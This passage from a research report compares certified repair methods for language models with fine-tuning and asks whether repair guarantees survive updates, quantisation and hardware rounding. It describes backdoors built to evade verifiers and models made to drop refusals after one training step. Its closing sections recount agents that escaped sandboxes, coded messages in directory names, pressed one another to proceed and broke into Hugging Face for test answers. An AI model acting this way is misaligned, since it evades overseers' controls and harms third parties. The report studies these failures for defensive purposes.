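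Proofs about what a steered model finally outputs exist only for very small networks, such as those that Uddin and colleagues studied.

### WARP against fine-tuning

Hsu and colleagues compared the WARP repair of text classifiers with two kinds of fine-tuning, both trained on the repair and preservation sets together. One was rank-2 LoRA on the same layer, which has 3,072 adjustable numbers, as many as the repair. The other was fine-tuning of every layer. In the table, "unseen attacks" are altered texts from outside the repair set, and "ordinary texts" are inputs that the adjusted model classified correctly before the repair.

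| Task and model | Method | Repair set | Preservation set | Unseen attacks | Ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | LoRA | 75.9% | 99.0% | 56.7% | 97.5% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 99.5% | 50.2% | 93.6% |
| | WARP | 100% | 100% | 69.0% | 91.4% |
| SST-2, BERT | LoRA | 91.9% | 99.6% | 60.0% | 98.0% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 99.5% | 56.7% | 93.8% |
| | WARP | 100% | 100% | 64.7% | 92.7% |
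| RTE, DistilBERT | LoRA | 62.7% | 97.5% | 32.3% | 97.0% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 36.3% | 80.8% |
| | WARP | 100% | 100% | 44.1% | 83.8% |
| RTE, BERT | LoRA | 45.5% | 98.0% | 40.6% | 99.0% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 98.0% | 40.1% | 87.4% |
| | WARP | 100% | 100% | 47.9% | 86.2% |

In all four settings, WARP did best on unseen attacks, beating full fine-tuning by up to 18.8 points, but it scored 5 to 13 points lower than LoRA on ordinary texts.

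Full fine-tuning matched WARP's 100% scores on the repair set. A developer can be just as certain of the fine-tuned model's scores, because testing every item on a finite list proves the result for that list. The certified radius can also be calculated the same way for a fine-tuned model. The solver adds direct control over the margins, so the developer can require a minimum instead of hoping that training produces it.

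The lead on unseen attacks comes partly from accepting lower ordinary accuracy. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, enlarging the preservation set raised ordinary accuracy to 95.8% but lowered accuracy on unseen attacks to 64.3%. This version still beats full fine-tuning on both measures, though it had three times as many protected examples. Reducing the repair set to 25 texts gave 96.2% ordinary accuracy and 51.0% on unseen attacks, both worse than LoRA.

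On RTE, WARP's lead means little in practice. The task has two possible answers, so random guessing would get about 50% right. WARP scored 44.1% and 47.9% on new altered texts, even though its certificates were valid for every text in the repair set.

The certificates cover very few, if any, of the unseen attacks. For DistilBERT on SST-2, Hsu and colleagues found that the median distance inside the model from an unseen attack to the nearest repaired text was 36.9 times the certified radius. Only five of the 1,207 attacks were within 20 radii of a repaired text.

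| Distance from the nearest repaired text | Attacks | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 radii | 5 | 100% |
| 20 to 25 | 49 | 87.8% |
| 25 to 30 | 180 | 82.2% |
| 30 to 35 | 267 | 74.5% |
| 35 to 40 | 271 | 68.6% |
| 40 to 50 | 324 | 60.5% |
| Over 50 | 111 | 46.8% |

The repair therefore helps well beyond the region where it is proven to work, but the benefit fades gradually as inputs get farther from those in the repair set. A developer could use this distance as a rough warning that the repair may not help with a new input.

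### FORGE against fine-tuning

The *FORGE* experiments by Hsu and colleagues come closer to a real safety patch because the models generate text. The experiments compare LoRA, full fine-tuning and the two versions of FORGE. The tables label the version with margin proofs "certified". The "null-space" version restricts each change to directions that neutral text rarely uses.

The bias score measures how unevenly toxicity is spread across demographic groups. It is the sum of the distances between each group's average toxicity and the overall average. If three groups average 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20, the overall average is 0.14 and the score is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.12. The table gives the reduction in this score on 1,886 prompts that were not used in the repair.

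| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | FORGE, certified | FORGE, null-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 76.8% | 92.3% | 72.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.1% | 84.4% | 79.0% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.8% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −7.3% (a rise) | 94.3% | 80.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.7% | 96.9% | 70.4% | 98.7% |

These reductions came with very different losses in fluency. Hsu and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step of ordinary text. Lower perplexity is better, and the next table shows how much it increased.

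| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | FORGE, certified | FORGE, null-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.5% | 407% | 7.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 108% | 8,188% | 6.9% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.6% | 3,110% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.4% | 7,438% | 20.4% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 188% | 29,620% | 11.9% | 10.5% |

Full fine-tuning severely damaged the models. The perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B rose from about 14 to more than 4,000. Its low bias score is therefore weak evidence of a successful repair, because incoherent text rarely expresses bias. Both versions of FORGE cut bias by at least 70% on every model and raised perplexity by at most about 20%.

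The bias score also falls when toxicity falls by the same percentage in every group, because a 70% drop in each group's toxicity shrinks the gaps between groups by 70%. The certified version cut GPT-2's toxicity by 70.9% and its bias by 72.3%, so it may have made the model less toxic for every group without reducing the relative differences between them.

### Does the certificate explain the advantage?

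Certified margins don't seem to make FORGE's repairs work better. The null-space version, which has none, reduced bias more than the certified version on three of the five models and reduced fluency less on all five. Both versions locate the responsible token, try out a change and undo it if the reply gets worse. Those steps probably account for much of FORGE's success.

How well a repair works may also depend on where in the model the toxic behaviour arises. Hsu and colleagues switched off parts of different layers and measured how much toxicity fell. In Llama-3.2-1B, the layer that contributed most was about two-thirds of the way through the network, just within the range that the null-space version edits. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was close to the output layer, where the certified version makes its edits. This fits the results, but Hsu and colleagues report it for only two models.

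The fine-tuning baselines were also at a disadvantage. They were trained on a few dozen prompts, whereas developers normally use far more for safety training. The training lowered the probability of the toxic continuations without supplying a better reply to imitate. If it penalised every token of "also a complete idiot", it taught the model to avoid "also" and "a" as well. FORGE changes only the position that matters, so fine-tuning on that position alone would be a fairer test of whether the solver itself helps.

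Results from *DELMAN* suggest that fine-tuning on a small dataset doesn't have to ruin a model. Llama2-7B kept its MT-Bench score after LoRA fine-tuning on 200 requests with written refusals, though Vicuna's fell by more than a point.

Hsu and colleagues checked whether full fine-tuning of GPT-2 would work better if it stopped earlier. They set limits on perplexity and ended training when the model exceeded them.

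| Method on GPT-2 | Cut in bias | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, stopped at 1.2 times the original perplexity | 82.6% | 22.9% |
| Stopped at 1.5 times | 79.0% | 51.8% |
| Stopped at 2 times | 89.3% | 136% |
| Stopped at 3 times | 88.2% | 225% |
| FORGE, certified | 72.3% | 7.4% |
| FORGE, null-space | 94.1% | 3.1% |

The null-space version beats all four on both measures, but the certified version doesn't. Fine-tuning with the strictest limit cut bias by ten points more than the certified version did, but raised perplexity three times as much. It reached that limit after one pass through the data, so a lower learning rate or stopping even earlier might have given a better balance between bias and perplexity. Hsu and colleagues didn't report this check for the four larger models, where fine-tuning did the most damage.

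They also compared FORGE with Attention Pruning, which removes parts of the network that contribute to bias. Attention Pruning cut bias by 73.9% on GPT-2, almost the same as the certified version, but raised perplexity by 19.2%.

FORGE seems to have an advantage when very few failures are available for training. As Hsu and colleagues increased the GPT-2 training set from one prompt to 42, the certified version's bias score fell in steps and never rose, while the scores for both kinds of fine-tuning rose and fell. Some of this stability is automatic, because most of the 42 prompts needed no repair and adding them leaves the weights unchanged.

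Another advantage of FORGE is that the developer can look up the prompt, position and token that led to each weight change. Fine-tuning blends the influence of all its examples, so a developer who finds a side effect can't easily trace it to one of them.

### Comparison by criterion

The next table lists the methods together, but their figures come from different tests, so a higher number in one column doesn't show that the method is better. None of these studies tried guaranteed repair on a jailbreak, and none ran DELMAN or Jailbreak Antidote on the *WARP* and *FORGE* tests.

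| Criterion | Guaranteed repair (WARP, certified FORGE) | Fine-tuning, including rapid response | Model editing (DELMAN) | Steering (Jailbreak Antidote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty on known cases | Proved for the listed conditions | No proof in advance, but running a finite list can confirm it | Same as fine-tuning | Same as fine-tuning |
| Reach to unseen cases | 44% to 69% correct on altered texts; toxicity down 71% to 90% on new prompts | Rapid response cut altered jailbreaks by 93.6% | Average attack success fell from 82.1% to 6.7% and from 23.2% to 0.1% | Attack success fell to between 0% and 22% on seven models |
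| Harm to other behaviour | 84% to 93% correct on ordinary texts; perplexity up 6% to 20% | Ranges from slightly more refusals to a collapse in fluency | MT-Bench up 0.07 on one model and down 0.58 on the other | Little change on ordinary tasks; may refuse borderline questions |
| Data needed | About 40 to 110 candidate failures, plus 50 to 800 protected inputs | One example per kind of jailbreak, plus generated attacks and ordinary questions | 200 harmful requests, with help from GPT-4 | A set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones |
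| Largest model shown | 3 billion weights | 9 billion weights; GPT-4o behind a filter | 7 billion weights | 72 billion weights |
| Audit trail | In FORGE, the prompt, position and token behind each change | The training examples, with no link to particular weights | The harmful words and the refusal tied to them | The direction and strength of the push |

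## Does a guarantee last once the model is in use?

A certificate applies to one exact set of weights. If the developer changes them, the proof is still correct for the old weights but doesn't cover the new ones. Developers often change weights by training models further, compressing them to cut costs or letting customers adapt them. Even if the weights stay the same, the hardware can compute slightly different numbers from those in the proof.

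### How much change a margin can absorb

In the repair worked by hand earlier, the safe token ends up 0.1 ahead of the harmful one at the hidden state (1, 2). Later changes to the model can erase this lead. If an update changes the output layer but not the hidden state, whose length is about 2.24, the safe token stays ahead as long as the difference between the two tokens' rows moves by less than 0.1/2.24, or about 0.045. This limit is a tenth of the difference's current length. A developer can check any such update against it without running the model.

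Most updates also alter earlier layers, which moves the hidden state. The developer has to run the prompt again to find out where it has moved, and the new margin then shows directly whether the guarantee still holds. Slack is therefore most useful against small changes with a known upper limit, such as rounding, and less useful against training runs, which normally have no such limit.

### Further training

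*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give the same output for every input and still react differently to the same training step. In a simplified version of the argument, two small networks both score refusal above compliance by a margin of 1 on a harmful prompt. Each then takes one training step on a harmless example, which adds 0.1 times that example's hidden state to the final weights.

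| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, harmless example | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden state, harmful prompt | (0, 1) | (−20, 1) |
| Final weights before the step | (1, 1) | (1, 21) |
| Margin for refusing, before | +1 | +1 |
| Final weights after the step | (1.1, 1) | (1.1, 21) |
| Margin for refusing, after | +1 | −1 |

The step raises the harmless example's score from 1 to 1.1 in both networks, but the second network now answers the harmful prompt. Before the step, no test of the outputs could have distinguished the networks, even with unlimited queries, and a certificate for the margin of 1 would have been valid for both.

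Bakman and colleagues then built language models with this weakness. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to refuse harmful requests at first but answer them after one more training step on 32 ordinary instructions. The table shows how often a classifier rated the models' replies to about 500 harmful instructions as safe, before and after one such step on various harmless data.

| Model | Before | Same 32 instructions | New instructions, same source | Instructions from another source | Maths problems |
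|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

The same trick worked for unlearning. The fragile Llama model produced none of the supposedly unlearned facts before the step and all of them afterwards.

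Bakman and colleagues made these models fragile on purpose and don't claim that ordinary training has this effect, so a repaired model won't necessarily fail after its next update. But milder damage does happen by accident. They cite earlier work in which overtraining on as few as ten harmless examples jailbroke a model.

After an update, the developer can restore certainty about a finite list of prompts by running them again. Tests from before the update and a certificate for the old weights can't replace this rerun.

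### Adapters and compression

Customers often adapt a model by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights such as the LoRA corrections described in the previous section. The combined model computes different hidden states, so the original certificate no longer applies and each customer's version needs its own check. Adapters are still easier to manage than other fine-tuning, because removing one restores the certified weights exactly. But even a small adapter can hide many random sequences until the next training step. When Bakman and colleagues increased the rank of a LoRA adapter from 2 to 16, the number of sequences it could hide grew roughly in proportion.

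Quantisation compresses a model by rounding its weights to a coarser grid. In the hand-worked repair, the safe token has the row (0.56, 0.32) and the harmful token has the row (0.94, 0.08). Rounding to the nearest 0.25 turns these into (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 0). Both tokens then have a logit of exactly 1, which reduces the certified margin to zero.

If the grid spacing is s, rounding moves each weight by at most s/2, and the margin at (1, 2) changes by at most 3s. Any spacing below 0.033 is therefore safe for a margin of 0.1. Real hidden states have many more entries. With 768 entries of size 1 and a spacing of 0.01, the margin could change by as much as 7.7. Rounding errors mostly cancel out, so a typical change would be about 0.11, but even that is more than the 0.1 margin in *FORGE*.

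The developer can avoid this problem by quantising first and repairing afterwards, with the repaired output layer stored in a higher-precision format. The proof then uses the hidden states that the compressed model computes. Certifying first and compressing later also carries a risk of deliberate sabotage, because attackers can build models that misbehave only after quantisation, according to studies that Bakman and colleagues cite.

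### Arithmetic on real hardware

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to hide backdoors from verifiers. They added a neuron that computes such a sum to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its result switched on a backdoor that changes the answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another got 0.11% right when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten, on the same graphics processor with the same software, because the batch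 size changed the order of the additions.

Szász and colleagues tested the altered networks on ten verifier set-ups, including several whose developers claimed they handled rounding correctly. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of operations. The verifiers had correctly bounded the network as a formula over exact real numbers, but the program that runs rounds its results. However, the hardest backdoor didn't fire in any of the eight environments tested, and all of these networks were built to fool a verifier.

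Without an attacker, slack in the margin can cover the rounding error. Uddin and colleagues calculated that their small networks, run in 64-bit arithmetic, differ from the exact versions by at most about 10^−13. They repeated key proofs with slack of 10^−9 or 10^−6, so those results also hold for the running program. To show why the slack matters, they constructed a claim with none. The solver proved the claim, but the program violated it by about 10^−16 on roughly a quarter of the region.

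Language models often run in much coarser formats, so they need a much larger margin. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 20 are 0.125 apart. Logits of 20.17 and 20.07 would both round to 20.125, which erases a margin of 0.1. A busy service also groups users' requests into batches of varying size, so the order of the additions may change from one minute to the next.

Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the hardware and software. If the program always adds numbers in the same known order, the verifier can compute valid bounds by using that order and the same precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the worst one, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness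 Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certificates that, like the radius in *WARP*, depend on a limit on how fast the output can change.

### What re-certification would cost

Developers of popular models would have to re-certify them often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each update combined many small training changes.

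Checking a list of repaired prompts is quick. If each reply takes ten seconds, one machine can run 1,000 prompts in under three hours, and several machines can share the work. Repairing the ones that fail again takes longer. *FORGE* allows up to 300 seconds per prompt, so redoing all 1,000 repairs could take 83 hours, or about 17 days a year if the model is updated five times. More machines wouldn't help much, because each repair has to preserve the ones before it. Hsu and colleagues set the 300-second limit for models of up to three billion weights, and larger models would need more time.

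The cross-sample constraints that protect earlier fixes in *FORGE* refer to particular hidden states. Further training changes those states, so the developer has to rebuild the constraints from the original prompts. Sometimes an old constraint no longer makes sense. If the updated model describes the retired nurse from the earlier example as "lovely", it never reaches the position where it used to write "idiot". The developer can reuse the list of prompts and failures, much as programmers keep tests for old bugs, but not the weight changes.

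A proof about a region takes longer to renew. To measure a certified radius, Uddin and colleagues repeatedly halve the range it could lie in. Narrowing a range of 1 to within 0.001 takes up to 12 solver calls. One of their harder proofs took 230 seconds. If every call took that long, measuring one radius would take up to 46 minutes for a transformer only eight numbers wide.

The prompt can also change even if the weights don't. Chatbots usually have a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that is placed before the user's message. Editing it changes every hidden state that follows. Adding saved facts about the user has the same effect, and those facts differ from person to person. A certificate for an exact prompt therefore has to include all of this text, and the developer must check it again whenever the text changes.

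### When anyone can download the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can undo a repair by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. If the developer had already released the unrepaired version, they can use an old copy instead. Bakman and colleagues cite studies in which researchers broke safety training by fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples, removing a small number of neurons, or making a small low-rank change to the weights. Other researchers have tried to train models to resist such tampering, but attackers who adapted to these defences got past them.

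A guaranteed repair is no better protected, since its proof assumes that the weights stay fixed. The guarantee can still be useful to people who want the repaired behaviour. A company that downloads the model can compare its copy with the published weights and recompute the margins, which it can't do with a model available only through a website. But a valid certificate doesn't show that the model is safe to adapt. A malicious publisher could release a fragile model whose listed margins are all correct but whose refusals fail the first time a customer fine-tunes it.

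### How OpenAI handled three failures

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The test results looked good, and people in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy.

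OpenAI's first fix was to edit the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also describes longer-term plans to change the model's training, revise system prompts and add guardrails.

A specification could have covered individual conversations that users reported, with a person writing a better reply to each. It couldn't have covered sycophancy in general, because a model should agree with users when they are right. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour issues "aren't perfectly quantifiable today". A rollback has an advantage over any new repair because it restores weights the developer already knows. Any certificates for the old version become valid again if the system prompt and computing set-up are also the same as before.

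The failure in July 2026 involved agents, models that act through software tools, often for many steps. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to break into software and retrieve a hidden text. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. They used Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes, to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the tests.

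OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model responsible and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. It also began isolating sandboxes more strictly, restricting internet access, and monitoring the models' written reasoning more closely. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also lists changes to training. None of these measures is a repair with a specification. OpenAI could have written a specification for particular recorded steps, such as stopping when an agent found leaked passwords, but it would have covered only those steps in those exact transcripts.

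In September 2026, Reuters reported that another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, and that OpenAI had responded by shelving its planned October release. "Stay within scope" is hard to turn into a specification for the weights, because the scope changes with each task and is usually given as ordinary prose in the prompt.

### Why agent failures don't fit next-token conditions

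The repairs in *FORGE* apply at a point where one token is clearly worse than another. In the Hugging Face incident, many of the agents' actions were ordinary. After OpenAI wiped their first message board, they built a new one by encoding messages in directory names. A condition that forbids creating directories would stop the model from doing routine work. A narrower condition would have to separate directory names that carry messages from those that don't, and the agents could invent a new code.

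The hidden state at each step also depends on everything the agent has read so far, including web pages, error messages and notes from other agents. One agent recognised that an attack on Hugging Face's systems was probably unauthorised and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. To certify the first agent's decision, a developer would need a proof that covers every message other agents might post.

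Whether a guarantee lasts also depends on the circumstances in which the model is used. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. A repair based on short, solvable tasks might not have covered the situation in which the failure appeared.

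Small failure rates also add up over an agent's many steps, just as they do over a long reply or repeated attempts.

### Limits on what an agent can do

A developer can instead restrict the actions that the surrounding software will carry out. For example, a firewall can block every connection except those to three approved addresses. If the firewall works correctly, it blocks all other connections whatever tokens the model produces. Unlike a certificate for the weights, this guarantee therefore holds under sampling and after fine-tuning, quantisation or a complete change of model.

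But the guarantee covers only the firewall. The model may still try to escape, and it will behave no better if somebody runs it without the firewall. So the model's training still needs to change even if the software limits work.

The limits also have to cover every service the agent can reach. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but Artifactory did because it needed to download packages. The agents got it to send requests on their behalf. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, revoked the agents' passwords and tightened access. By 8 July, the agents had found another way to reach the internet through it.
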